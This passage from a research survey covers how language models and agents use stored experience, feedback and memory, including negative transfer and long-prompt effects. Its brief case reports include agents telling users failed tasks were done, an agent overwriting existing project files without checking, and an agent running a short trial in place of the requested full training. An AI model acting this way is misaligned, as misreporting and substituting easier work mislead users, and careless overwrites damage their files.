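| All answers, no verdicts | 3.4 | 30.8 | 5.6 | 38.8 |
| All answers, true verdicts | 18.4 | 45.8 | 17.0 | 58.2 |
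| All answers, reversed verdicts | 9.8 | 28.2 | 9.8 | 44.8 |
| Wrong answers only | 6.0 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 20.8 |
| Correct answers only | 64.8 | 66.0 | 83.6 | 81.4 |

The model does use the verdicts, since adding true ones raised accuracy by 11 to 19 points over the same arrangement without them. Kwon and colleagues found a weaker effect for scores beside stored programs. Dropping the wrong answers raised accuracy far more than adding verdicts did. But wrong answers aren't the naive method's only weakness, because when the history included all answers with true verdicts, using a random tenth of it worked much better than using all of it.

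In both 2024 studies, the models answered without reasoning first. Monea and colleagues suggest that models might learn from mistakes if they reasoned about them explicitly, but their experiments did not test this.

### What a filter throws away

Keeping only successes leaves the history with no records of problems the model never solves, a drawback that average results don't show. In an invented example, half the problems are easy and the model solves 80 percent of them, while the other half are hard and it solves 10 percent. After 200 problems, the memory holds 80 easy successes and 10 hard ones. A prompt with 16 randomly chosen records would contain about 14 easy problems and 2 hard ones, although the next problem is just as likely to be hard as easy. Fetching records similar to the next problem corrects this imbalance only if the memory contains some successes on similar problems.

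Monea and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless strings such as "label_1042", so the models could find the right label only by luck. On CLINC150, Naive+ ended at 27.6 percent accuracy for Llama, 20.4 for Qwen2.5-7B and 14.4 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. When the prompt started with one correct example of each label, the three models ended at 59.0, 60.2 and 81.8 percent. The models could use successes well, but without those examples they never guessed many of the labels correctly.

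When a model lacks correct answers to draw on, another model can supply them. Wu and colleagues had their three models take turns on the medical problems and store correct answers in a shared memory. The models had different strengths. For example, Claude 3 Haiku could recognise chronic rhinosinusitis, which GPT-3.5 struggled with. Accuracy reached 83.5 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for the best model working alone with its own successes. Much of that gain came from Claude. When the models took turns but the memory held only Claude's successes, accuracy was already 81.5 percent, compared with 65.3 percent when it held only GPT-3.5's.

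### Where records of failure help

Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Recursive Thinking*, found notes about failures more useful than notes about successes. Their system works on one problem for many rounds and gets no outside verdict. In each round the model:

1. writes one or more solutions, using its notes so far;
2. judges them itself and picks the best;
3. compares the others with the best one and adds short notes on what to avoid.

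On AIME 2025, notes phrased as "don'ts" led to higher accuracy than notes on what had worked, for both GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. But a majority vote over 64 independent attempts already reached 96.7 and 93.3 percent, respectively, and the full system reached 100, a difference of only one or two of the 30 problems.

Notes of this kind also suit retries. Every AIME problem has one correct answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, and the notes include answers that the model has already rejected. Ruling out those answers helps only when the model retries the same problem. Notes about methods could help on other problems, and Zhuang and colleagues propose collecting them across problems as future work.

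Their programming results depend less on the notes. On 203 hard problems, OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 63.5 to 73.9 percent over eight rounds. The notes and the strategies based on them account for 3.0 of those 10.4 points, and the other 7.4 came from running tests that the model had written itself. For o3, the notes and strategies account for 4.5 points and the tests for 10.3.

The system also comes close to filtering, because it keeps its best solution in the prompt in full and reduces the failures to notes. *Meta-TTL* (2026) goes further and removes the attempts. A second model reads the earlier episodes of a task and writes guidance, including warnings marked "DO NOT", and the acting model receives only this guidance for its next try.

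Tu and colleagues, by contrast, show models their failed attempts in full and still find that feedback helps. Models retry each problem for up to 20 rounds, and each score is the best accuracy in any round. Averaged over six benchmarks, models reached 66.8 percent when they saw their earlier attempts without feedback, 71.0 with their own critiques, and 79.3 with the best type of feedback. On GPQA, telling models truthfully whether their answers were right raised accuracy from 80.0 to 99.5 percent, but its questions are multiple choice with four options, so a model can find the answer by elimination within 20 rounds.

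They also report that three methods that draw on earlier, different problems average 62.1 to 64.0 percent, below the 66.8 percent reached without feedback. This gap may not be negative transfer, because the 66.8 percent is the best of 20 rounds on the same problem. Their closest result to a single attempt is a run at high reasoning effort, which also averages 62.1 percent. If these averages cover the same models, earlier problems made little difference either way.

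The most informative test of the verdict's role used prompts that always called the answer correct, or always incorrect, regardless of whether it was. The table compares the best accuracy (in percent) over 20 rounds under each of these prompts with the best accuracy when the models critiqued their own answers.

| Feedback | AIME 2025, GPT-5 mini | AIME 2025, o4-mini | GPQA, GPT-5 mini | GPQA, o4-mini |
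|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own critique | 93.3 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 78.8 |
| Always "correct" | 90.0 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 75.8 |
| Always "incorrect" | 91.7 | 83.3 | 79.3 | 72.7 |

GPT-5 mini hardly changed, while o4-mini lost up to 18 points. On AIME, constant praise did more damage than constant criticism. Tu and colleagues suggest that praise led the models to accept their first answer, while criticism made them check it. On GPQA, constant criticism did more damage to o4-mini than constant praise. False verdicts changed o4-mini's results, so it must have been acting on them. This fits the anchoring experiments, in which some models, but not all, recovered when the prompt labelled a draft as wrong.

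It remains unclear, even for retries, whether to quote failures or summarise them. When Tu and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5's full attempts with a condensed memory, its best accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 fell from 60.0 percent to 50.0 with one memory method (three fewer problems solved) and to 56.7 with another (one fewer). On the programming benchmark LiveBench, the losses were 6 and 3 points.

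So the disagreement between the 2024 and 2026 studies may come from the tasks more than from the models. On new problems, Wu and Monea and their colleagues quoted failures in full with only a verdict, and the failures did harm or helped little. On retries, failures helped both as short notes and as full attempts with critiques. None of these four studies tested short notes about failures on new problems, the case that matters most to a developer with a long history.

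### Training models to use feedback

Training can also teach models to use feedback better. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model without this training failed to use feedback. Gemini 2.5 Flash received a precise critique of its solution to a differential equation and gave the same wrong answer again. After a second critique, it repeated the answer, this time without any reasoning.

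The training turns ordinary mathematics problems into conversations between a student and a teacher. The teacher can be the same model as the student, but it also sees the reference solution. When the student gets a problem wrong, the teacher writes a critique without giving away the answer, and the student tries again. The student earns a reward only if it reaches the correct answer within a fixed number of turns. In tests with untrained models, a check flagged the teacher for revealing the solution in about 0.3 percent of cases.

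After training on mathematics alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash worked with a teacher on three other kinds of problem. The table compares it with the original model and with one trained with standard reinforcement learning on single attempts. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Original model | Single-attempt training | Training with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
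| Codeforces (programming) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Average | 31.9 | 31.9 | 38.9 |

Single-attempt training made no difference on average, so the gain seems to come from practice with critiques and not from more mathematics. Two thirds of that gain came from the language puzzles. In another test, on ten tasks without a teacher, such as Wordle, poker and solving a maze, the average rose from 46.9 to 51.7 percent. Two of the tasks accounted for two thirds of this increase, and on three of the ten the trained model did worse than at least one of the other models.

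A companion paper, *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), compares two ways of training on such conversations. In one, the model imitates its own successful conversations. In the other, it practises and learns from the difference between conversations that succeed and those that fail. The second method worked much better, so filtering to successes may waste information in training too. The skill carried over from mathematics to programming and vice versa.

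These trained models receive a critique from a teacher who knows the answer. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to learn from their own earlier episodes. Qwen3-8B played each game three times in a row with the full record in its prompt, and its reward was the number of games it won. Since a win in the third game counts as much as one in the first, the model gains from using an early game to gather information. They trained on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle, and tested on 256 instances each of two others, a maze with an unknown layout and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The table shows the share of third games that each model won.

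| Game | Original model | Single-game training | Three-game training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

The gains over the original model are far larger than the sampling error of a difference, which is about 4 points. The drop on Mastermind after single-game training is only 6 points and could be chance. Three-game training also made the model explore more. After losing the first game, it visited an average of 4.7 new positions in the second, compared with 1.6 for the original model. Single-game training alone raised this to 4.1, so most of the extra exploration does not depend on training with a history of earlier games.

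Lin and colleagues limited the training to three games because longer histories would not fit in the model's context window of about 32,000 tokens. The games share the same rules and the same hidden layout or code, so the model is again retrying the same problem.

*RubricEM* (2026) comes closer to training for new problems. The model practises writing reflections on its attempts, and another model scores how useful each one would be later. Only the best valid reflection enters a shared store. When the model first attempts a problem, it can draw on reflections from other problems, and when it attempts the problem again, it gets its earlier reflection on that problem. Because the method selects reflections rather than answers, a failed attempt can still contribute. Comparing accuracy on first attempts with and without the store would show whether the reflections help on problems the model hasn't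 seen.

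## Lessons that were true for one problem and false for the next

A reflection on one problem can be accurate and still mislead a model on another. For example, the rule about fence posts would give the wrong answer for the round pond. Retrying the same problem doesn't normally carry this risk, because the facts of the problem haven't changed. Storing only correct answers doesn't remove the risk, since a correct solution to the fence problem contains the same rule.

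*MemTrapBench* (2026), a benchmark of errors that memory causes, includes two versions of this failure. In one, a model applies a strategy that worked before to a case that needs a different one. In the other, it avoids the right strategy because it received negative feedback on an earlier attempt that used it.

### When the rule changes between examples

Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, isolated the effect with small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, which they trained from scratch on number problems. Each example gives two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, and an output y. There are two kinds of task:

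- linear: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂
- quadratic: y = (w₁x₁² + w₂x₂²) / √3

The model has to infer the hidden weights w₁ and w₂ from the examples. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the input (3, −1) gives 1 under the linear rule and about 6.35 under the quadratic rule.

The prompt contains some linear examples, then some quadratic ones, then a quadratic input whose output the model must predict. The quadratic examples have new weights, so the linear ones hold no information about the answer, although every one of them is correct. Write E(m, n) for the average squared error after m linear and n quadratic examples. The interference is

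E(m, n) − E(0, n)

which is the extra error due to the linear examples.

With no linear examples, the error was almost always near zero once the model had seen more than two quadratic ones, as expected, since two examples are enough to determine two weights. Linear examples raised the error, and when few quadratic examples followed, the first few linear ones caused most of the increase. Each further quadratic example reduced the error by less than the one before, and more were needed after a longer run of linear examples. Rød and colleagues plot the recovery as curves but don't say how many quadratic examples a full recovery takes.

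Recovery also depended on training. Models trained on linear tasks and then quadratic ones recovered fastest. Models trained on a random mix from the start recovered least, and after many linear examples, extra quadratic ones barely helped them. The fast recovery may mostly reflect a bias toward the rule learned last, since the same models did clearly worse when the switch went from quadratic to linear. None of the training sequences contained a switch, whereas ordinary text often changes subject, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to large language models.

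### When the task changes within a conversation

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement on chat models in *LLM Task Interference*. They filled a conversation with six turns of one task, using correct reference answers in place of the model's own, and then asked a question from another task. The table shows the change in accuracy on multiple-choice abstract algebra questions, as a percentage of zero-shot accuracy.

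| Task in the six earlier turns | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (no switch) | +16.2 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +32.9 |
| Summarising news | −10.4 | −7.6 | −19.3 | −22.6 |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1 | −7.6 | −12.3 | −8.5 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | +1.8 | −9.2 | −13.1 | +12.2 |

Accuracy fell in 10 of the 12 switches, and wrong answers can't be the reason because the history contained none. Some of the falls are uncertain, such as GPT-3.5's two, which are about the size of their reported error. When the final question was about the sentiment of a film review, a switch changed accuracy by only −5.3 to +2.7 percent.

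Gupta and colleagues looked for a way to predict which switches do harm. The length of the earlier answers had no correlation with the loss, and the distance between the two tasks, as ranked by several language models, had only a weak one. They also measured how far the history moves a model away from the answer it would have given alone. If r is that answer, u the question and h the history, the sensitivity is the average of

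log [ P(r | u) / P(r | u, h) ]

A positive value means that the history made the original answer less likely, which can be good if that answer was wrong. Llama 2 had its highest value, 31.5, after six algebra examples, but its accuracy hardly changed.

Whether a history seems to help or hurt can depend on the baseline. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026), which extends the question to models that also take images, compares a switched history with a history of the same task. This controls for the presence of a history, but it doesn't measure negative transfer. In the table above, film reviews raised Mistral's accuracy on algebra by 12 percent over zero-shot, but that accuracy was about 16 percent lower than with a history of algebra questions (112.2 against 132.9).

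### When a tool changes

The clearest test with agents comes from *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026). An agent first completes a task with a calendar, a task list or a mail program, and the attempt counts only if it succeeds. The agent then gets a second task of the same kind. Between the tasks, one detail of the tool may change without any error message. For example, the calendar may rename its participant field from "attendees" to "guests". If the agent still writes "attendees", the calendar accepts the request but stores an event without participants.

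Six models from 2026 took part. In one version of the test, the documentation was incomplete. For instance, it listed priority as 1 to 4 without specifying which end was highest. Agents without experience had to guess, and succeeded in 63 percent of tasks. Agents with experience of the current version of the tool succeeded in 100 percent, and those with experience of the other version in 23 percent. Records that were accurate when the agents made them therefore raised the success rate by 37 points if the tool had not changed, and lowered it by 40 if it had.

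The agents failed mainly because they stopped checking. When the documentation was complete, agents without experience succeeded in 88 to 100 percent of tasks, compared with 26 to 49 percent for agents with outdated experience. Even when the prompt included the tool's current definition, which listed "guests", experienced agents succeeded only about half the time. At most 6 percent of experienced agents searched the documentation before acting. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

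These are small artificial services, and real changes often produce at least some errors. However, the same problem appeared by accident in a standard benchmark, ALFWorld. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten successful records of similar household tasks, taken from an earlier project that used a slightly different command format. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 72.4 percent of 134 tasks without the records and 20.1 percent with them. Rewriting 19 of the records' 877 lines into the current format raised its success to 82.1 percent, although the records were still about 15,000 tokens long. Cutting the original records to about 2,000 tokens raised it only to 23.1 percent, so length was a minor part of the problem for this model. Length mattered more for the 72-billion-parameter version, which solved 69.4 percent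 of tasks with the full records, 80.6 percent with the shortened ones and 88.1 percent with the rewritten ones.

### Four ways a stored lesson misfires

In other cases nothing about the tools changes, and the agent carries a lesson to a problem it doesn't fit.

**A reversed control.** Wu, Passenger and Song (2026), in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, studied an agent that plays games without instructions. Each game is a series of levels with the same controls but different layouts and objects, and often a different way to win. Between turns, the agent keeps only the scripts and notes it has written, so its files show what it believed at each point. In one game, the horizontal direction that brings two markers together reverses between levels 4 and 5 and again at level 6. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent carried the level 4 direction into level 5.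 The agent can test its scripts against a complete log of past moves, but that can't expose this kind of error, because the direction was correct on level 4.

*GEPA-Curator* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined GEPA, a method in which one model reads an agent's failures and rewrites the instructions the agent receives on every later task. Some of the tasks, on a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, were practically impossible because their wording didn't identify the project or group. After two such failures, the evaluator suggested browsing projects and groups by hand. The rewritten instructions then told the agent to explore exhaustively and to look through its own groups and projects first.

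This made the agent fail a task it had been able to do, finding a guide to web accessibility standards. Before the change, the agent saw the right project on its starting page, searched that project's files and reached the guide in five actions. Afterwards it went through its own projects, several lists of public ones and the help pages, and used up all 30 actions without finding the guide. The change was kept because the score on that batch of 16 tasks rose from 8 to 9. In a wider test, the agent eventually solved nearly all of 16 improvable tasks when GEPA trained on them together with easy tasks, but never more than 12 when the added tasks were impossible.

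**Programming advice from other fields.** Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, gave coding agents three memories from other programming benchmarks. They looked at tasks that the agent had solved alone and failed with memories, and sorted the causes into three kinds:

- An irrelevant memory with a superficial resemblance leads the agent to wrong assumptions.
- A memory about testing gives the agent false confidence, so it relies on its own superficial checks and misses part of the specification.
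- The agent follows a good general practice where the task calls for something else.

In one example of careless reuse, an agent had a memory of how to write a complete solution file in R. It used the same method on a C++ project and overwrote the existing files without checking their structure. Kim and colleagues don't report how often each kind occurs.

*STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports its worst failure in ScienceWorld, on a family of tasks about finding living things. An agent without memory solves these tasks, but Hermes, an open-source agent program with built-in memory, scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. It had retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking but opposite goal and followed it exactly. Searching memory by similarity of meaning makes this mistake easy, because "heat the tin until it melts" and "cool the tin until it solidifies" differ in little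 but direction.

### Concrete procedures and abstract advice

These cases suggest a trade-off in how to store experience. A concrete record, such as a list of commands, can save the agent a lot of work when it still applies, but the agent may run it blindly even when it doesn't. General advice, such as "test your changes before submitting", applies to more problems but helps less with each one.

Kim and colleagues compared four formats, ranging from the most concrete to the most abstract. GPT-5 mini had three attempts at each of 491 tasks, and the table shows the share it solved at least once.

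| Memory from other benchmarks | Contents | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 52.3 |
| Trajectory | All commands and their outputs | 53.4 |
| Workflow | A goal and the reusable commands | 53.8 |
| Summary | What happened, and why it succeeded or failed | 54.6 |
| Insight | A general lesson that names no specific files | 56.0 |

The formats rank in the order the trade-off predicts, but the differences are small. The agent solved 18 more tasks with the best format than with no memory, and 5 more with the most concrete one. Concrete records still lowered scores on individual benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2, for example, the agent solved 27.0 percent of tasks with trajectories and 31.5 percent without memory.

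All these memories came from different kinds of programming, which favours general advice. Concrete records do much better when the situation stays the same. In Li and colleagues' experiments, newly collected ALFWorld records in the current format raised the smaller model's success from 72.4 to 79.9 percent. On a travel-planning test, full records of past plans raised the larger model's success from 0.3 to 11.3 percent, while a condensed version raised it to only 6.4 percent.

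Whether a concrete record is worth showing therefore depends on how often it still applies. Suppose it adds g points when it fits the next problem and costs l points when it doesn't. It helps on average only if it fits in more than

l / (g + l)

of cases. In *Experience Rot*, with incomplete documentation, g is 37 and l is 40, so the tool has to be unchanged about 52 percent of the time. For the smaller model in ALFWorld, g is 7.5 and l is 52.3, which puts the threshold at about 87 percent. These are rough figures from artificial tests, but they show why one kind of record can be a good bet for a tool that people rarely change and a bad one elsewhere.

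Zhu and colleagues describe abstract memories as safer but weaker. In their ScienceWorld tests with the stronger model, ReasoningBank, which stores general reasoning strategies, scored 90.4, compared with 80.6 for no memory and 55.8 for Hermes. But Hermes and ReasoningBank differ in much more than how concrete their memories are, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstraction.

Abstract advice isn't always safe, either. The instruction to explore exhaustively was abstract, and it affected every later task because it was in the agent's general instructions, whereas a stored procedure affects only the tasks for which the agent retrieves it. Agents can also misuse advice. One of Kim and colleagues' agents, which had to improve a program that learns to navigate mazes, retrieved a lesson about checking that the necessary files exist before an expensive experiment. The agent used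 this lesson to justify a short trial run in place of the full training.

Lessons from failures can transfer well if the same kind of failure recurs. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that a memory drawn from 16 failed tasks raised success on 86 unseen tasks by 9 to 17 points, but only where those tasks still contained the failures the memory addressed.

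### Storing a value as a question

One remedy is to record that something varies, instead of recording its latest value. In two of the three ARC-AGI-3 runs, the agent rewrote its script so that it had to specify the control's direction each time. On level 6, it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, the agent replaced the old direction with the new one, and was wrong again when the control switched back.

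The evidence for this fix comes from one game and three runs, and Wu and colleagues describe its effect without scoring it. The third run still cleared all 183 levels and had the highest overall efficiency of the seven runs in the study, so the repeated mistake can't have done much harm there. The agent never made the same change in its notes, where it recorded the direction as a fact for each level without adding that it needed checking. In another run, with a smaller Qwen model, the agent made its script less general. The script took the step size as an input on level 2, but on level 3 the agent replaced that input with fixed numbers.

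Xu and colleagues tested ways of making agents check. The table shows the success rate, in percent, of agents with outdated experience in the conversation.

| Added to the new task | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 23 |
| Instruction to read the documentation first | 99 | 25 |
| Instruction to read back the stored result and correct it | 91 | 69 |

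Reading the documentation works only if it contains the answer. Reading back the result works either way, but it takes 6.5 to 10.6 model calls per task, compared with about 3 for an agent whose experience is still valid. The agent must also be able to see and undo its mistake, so reading back would not help with an email already sent. Telling the agent that the service had been updated raised success only from 46 to 50 percent. Success fell to 29 percent when the instruction to read the documentation was in the general instructions at the start instead of beside the new request. The agents followed it on the first task but ignored it on the second.

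### Attaching the contrasting case

Zhu and colleagues built STRATA to try to prevent confusion between opposite goals. It labels each stored procedure with its operation and target, and links procedures whose operations are opposites. Retrieving one procedure also brings up its opposite, with a warning not to confuse the two.

| Links between opposite procedures | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
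|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 89.5 | 43.8 |
| Placed by hand | 89.8 | 95.4 | 44.9 |
| Placed by a rule | 96.7 | 98.6 | 45.6 |

The gain is small in WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, which fits the explanation because few operations there have an opposite. But ScienceWorld has only 23 tasks here, so an average rise of 18 points is about 414 points in total, and a single task can add 200 by going from −100 to 100. Two or three tasks could account for the whole improvement. The ALFWorld gain is better evidence, at about 12 of 134 tasks. The rule also depends on a hand-written list of opposites (heat and cool, create and delete), and neither pair obviously covers the tasks about living things on which Hermes did so badly. All the tests used models from one family, DeepSeek-V4, and the method relies on the model following the warning.

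Yu and colleagues use contrast earlier, when a model draws the lesson. Their addition to GEPA, the Curator, can show the model a past success on a task next to the new failure, so it doesn't have to guess what went wrong. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, adding past successes raised GEPA's score on the standard test set from 38.0 to 46.8 percent.

### Choosing records by more than resemblance

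The Curator also decides which tasks the model should learn from. It skips tasks whose failures seem to come from something other than the instructions, such as a missing tool or an inconsistent judge. This selection alone raised the AppWorld score from 38.0 to 46.9 percent, and both functions together raised it to 58.7. The reported spread of about 2 points comes from repeated tests of each final set of instructions, so it may not show how much the scores would vary if GEPA ran again from the start. The full Curator raised average success on the four websites in the WebArena tests from 78.7 to 82.1 percent with one model doing the rewriting and from 79.5 to 84.5 with another.

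STRATA filters when it retrieves a record. Each stored record gets a score, which is a weighted sum of four kinds of match with the new task:

score = 0.40 × content + 0.25 × purpose + 0.30 × labels + 0.05 × shared words

The label term is the number of labels the record and the task share, divided by the number of distinct labels across both. If the new task is to cool tin, a record about cooling tin shares both labels, "cool" and "tin", and gets 2/2 = 1. A record about heating tin shares only "tin" out of three distinct labels and gets 1/3. If both records get 0.9 for content and purpose and 0.5 for shared words, the cooling record scores 0.91 overall, and the heating record, which is about the opposite task, scores 0.71.

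The right record now ranks first, but the opposite one still scores far above 0.35, STRATA's cutoff for including a record. The labels can't keep it out of the prompt if there is room for several records, which is why the warnings are useful. Removing the label term lowered the average over five test sets from 75.3 to 60.9. But STRATA also uses the retrieval score to merge and delete memories, so retrieval may account for only part of that loss.

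More sophisticated selection doesn't always help. Kim and colleagues had a model pick the three most useful memories from 20 candidates, or rewrite the retrieved memories to suit the new task. On three benchmarks, agents solved 58.4 percent of tasks without memory, 59.8 with the model's selection, 60.8 with rewriting and 63.0 with the three memories closest in meaning to the new task. That last method solved about nine more of the 290 tasks than the model's selection did, a difference that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that it is hard to know before a long task begins what knowledge it will require.

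## The length of the record and the model's own thinking

Showing a model fewer records also shortens its prompt, which may explain part of the benefit of careful selection. A long prompt could do harm in three ways. The history can outgrow the context window and force the program to drop records. The useful part of the history can become harder to find. And a reasoning model may think for less time, or check its work less, when a lot of text comes before the problem.

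Developers can check for an overfull context window by counting tokens, including those the model will need for its reasoning. In a window of 128,000 tokens, a history of 115,000 leaves 13,000 for the new problem and everything the model writes, and a reasoning model can use twice that on one olympiad problem. Most experiments that found negative transfer used far shorter prompts, so the other two effects are more likely explanations.

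### Good examples in long prompts

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, gave the 8-billion-parameter model Ministral-3-8B problems from MATH-500, preceded by different amounts of worked solutions. These were correct solutions that the model had produced for other problems, some chosen at random and some from problems similar to the new one. The similar ones were longer because they came from harder problems, which the model had solved on some attempts and failed on others.

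| Examples in the prompt | Average prompt length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) | Answers that match an example's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5 | – |
| Three random | 3,859 | 68.1 | 15.1 |
| One similar | 3,807 | 68.5 | 14.9 |
| Three similar | 11,112 | 26.5 | 64.3 |

Cutting the longest prompt to about a third of its length recovered 42 points, but the model still scored 19 points below its zero-shot baseline. So its own correct answers hurt its performance a lot here, although in *StreamBench* such answers raised average accuracy on every test set.

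Most of the errors with the longest prompt were answers to the wrong problem. Going from one similar example to three lowered accuracy by 42 points and raised the share of answers that matched an example by 49 points. The model seems not to have distinguished the problem it had to solve from the examples.

Length seems to matter more than the number of examples, since performance was equally poor with one long example and with three short ones of the same total length. But the long example was also harder and closer to the new problem, which may have offset the effect of having fewer examples.

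A second test tried to hold the quality of the examples constant. Zhang and colleagues had a model rewrite MATH-500 problems into new ones that are solved the same way, then used each new problem and its solution as an ideal example for the original. One such example raised accuracy well above the score with no examples. They then lengthened the prompt by repeating the ideal example or by adding unrelated examples. In both versions, accuracy improved at first but eventually fell below the score with no examples. They conclude that length alone is enough to lower accuracy.

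Repeating the example doesn't quite isolate the effect of length, though, because repetition also makes a model more likely to copy a text, as Xu, Liu and colleagues found with single sentences. Zhang and colleagues also discarded pairs whose final answers were identical, so a model that copied the example's answer would always be wrong. Lengthening the prompt with text that contains nothing to copy would isolate length better.

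### Shorter thinking after irrelevant text

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad problems with short answers. The models saw each problem alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays that the prompt labelled as old data, and as the second turn of a conversation that began with an unrelated problem. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the average number of reasoning tokens (in thousands) in brackets.

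| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | After an unrelated problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 (28.8) | 67.8 (16.4) | 67.0 (17.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 (9.2) | 67.0 (6.3) | 71.0 (7.5) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.8 (24.2) | 64.0 (11.9) | 69.3 (19.8) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 (23.1) | 80.3 (19.9) | 82.5 (21.7) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 (29.6) | 70.8 (23.4) | 72.8 (30.4) |

All five models thought less after Shakespeare, and GPT-OSS-120B cut its reasoning in half. With 400 problems, the standard error of a difference is about 3 points, so several of the accuracy losses could be chance taken singly. But the same five models also answered GPQA questions, and an unrelated first problem lowered accuracy in all ten comparisons, by 3.8 points on average. (He and colleagues found much larger losses in competition mathematics, and gains on GPQA, but with smaller models and up to three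 earlier problems.)

The irrelevant text mostly shortened the model's checking. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after 797 tokens when the problem was alone and after 698 when a passage of Shakespeare came before it. After that first answer, it wrote about 1,680 more tokens with the passage, compared with about 2,620 without it.

To show that the extra text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning in 21 percent of cases with no Shakespeare, 26 percent with 128 tokens of it and 46 percent with 16,000. Words that often begin a check, such as "wait" and "alternatively", became rarer. The model also rated its confidence in the same unfinished reasoning higher, choosing the top level in 62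 percent of cases without the extra text and 90 percent with 16,000 tokens.

The subject of the text made little difference to accuracy, which stayed within a point for both models tested when olympiad lemmas and their proofs replaced Shakespeare. Even a few hundred tokens of text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on MATH-500 by 18 percent, and long prompts shortened it by about half.

It is harder to show that shorter thinking causes the lower accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash's thinking on GPQA was 74 percent shorter after an unrelated problem, but its accuracy fell only 0.9 points. GPT-OSS-120B's thinking was 66 percent shorter after text by Shakespeare, and its accuracy fell 20.7 points. Some of the thinking that models skip is probably unnecessary. In a smaller test of 30 olympiad problems with 50 attempts each, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard problems.

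Rodionov and colleagues tried several ways to restore the missing thought:

- Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to finished reasoning raised Gemma's accuracy from 67.0 to 68.3 percent with Shakespeare still in the prompt, and to 71.8 when they removed it before the check. Qwen3.5-27B recovered less, from 67.8 to 69.3 at best, against 74.5 when it worked alone.
- An instruction to use maximum effort made GPT-OSS-120B write 14 percent more after Shakespeare. It wrote about 14 percent more without Shakespeare too, so the gap stayed at half.
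- Training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on examples with irrelevant text in front restored the length of its reasoning almost completely. On MATH-500 it used 2,806 tokens after Shakespeare and 2,869 alone. Its accuracy was still 2.3 points lower after Shakespeare, compared with 3.1 before the training. After a long unrelated conversation, the gap grew slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.3.

The Olmo result is the best evidence that lost thinking time isn't the whole explanation. The trained model thought for as long as it did when given the problem alone and still made more mistakes, so the extra text must also have made the thinking less effective.

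### Correct demonstrations and reasoning models

A model may try to use a history of solved problems, unlike text from Shakespeare. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether good demonstrations help reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters. For each test problem, they fetched the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000, each with a full chain of thought by DeepSeek-R1. Two of the five models had trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the style was familiar to them.

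Every model did worse with the demonstrations than without them. One demonstration lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 6 to 16 percent, and three lowered it by up to 35 percent. On GPQA, one demonstration lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percent and three lowered it by 4 to 8 percent. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek had already stopped using demonstrations when it tested its own reasoning models because it was concerned they might lower the scores.

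Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the losses. One is that a model treats two similar problems as the same and copies steps. In their example, the model was given a demonstration that splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums around 18, then had to arrange the same digits into a number divisible by 22. It concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions both add up to 18. Wang and colleagues count this as a mistake, but it's correct, so any error in the solution must be elsewhere. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to be equal or to differ by a multiple of 11. They can't differ by 11, because 36 is even, or by 22, because one sum would have to be 29 and four of these digits add up to at most 26.

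The other reason is that a model fails to adapt the method from a correct example to a new problem. In one case, the example had a rule against choosing two neighbours, and its solution listed every forbidden pair. The new problem, about a row of 16 chairs, ruled out three consecutive occupied chairs, but the model applied the rule about pairs.

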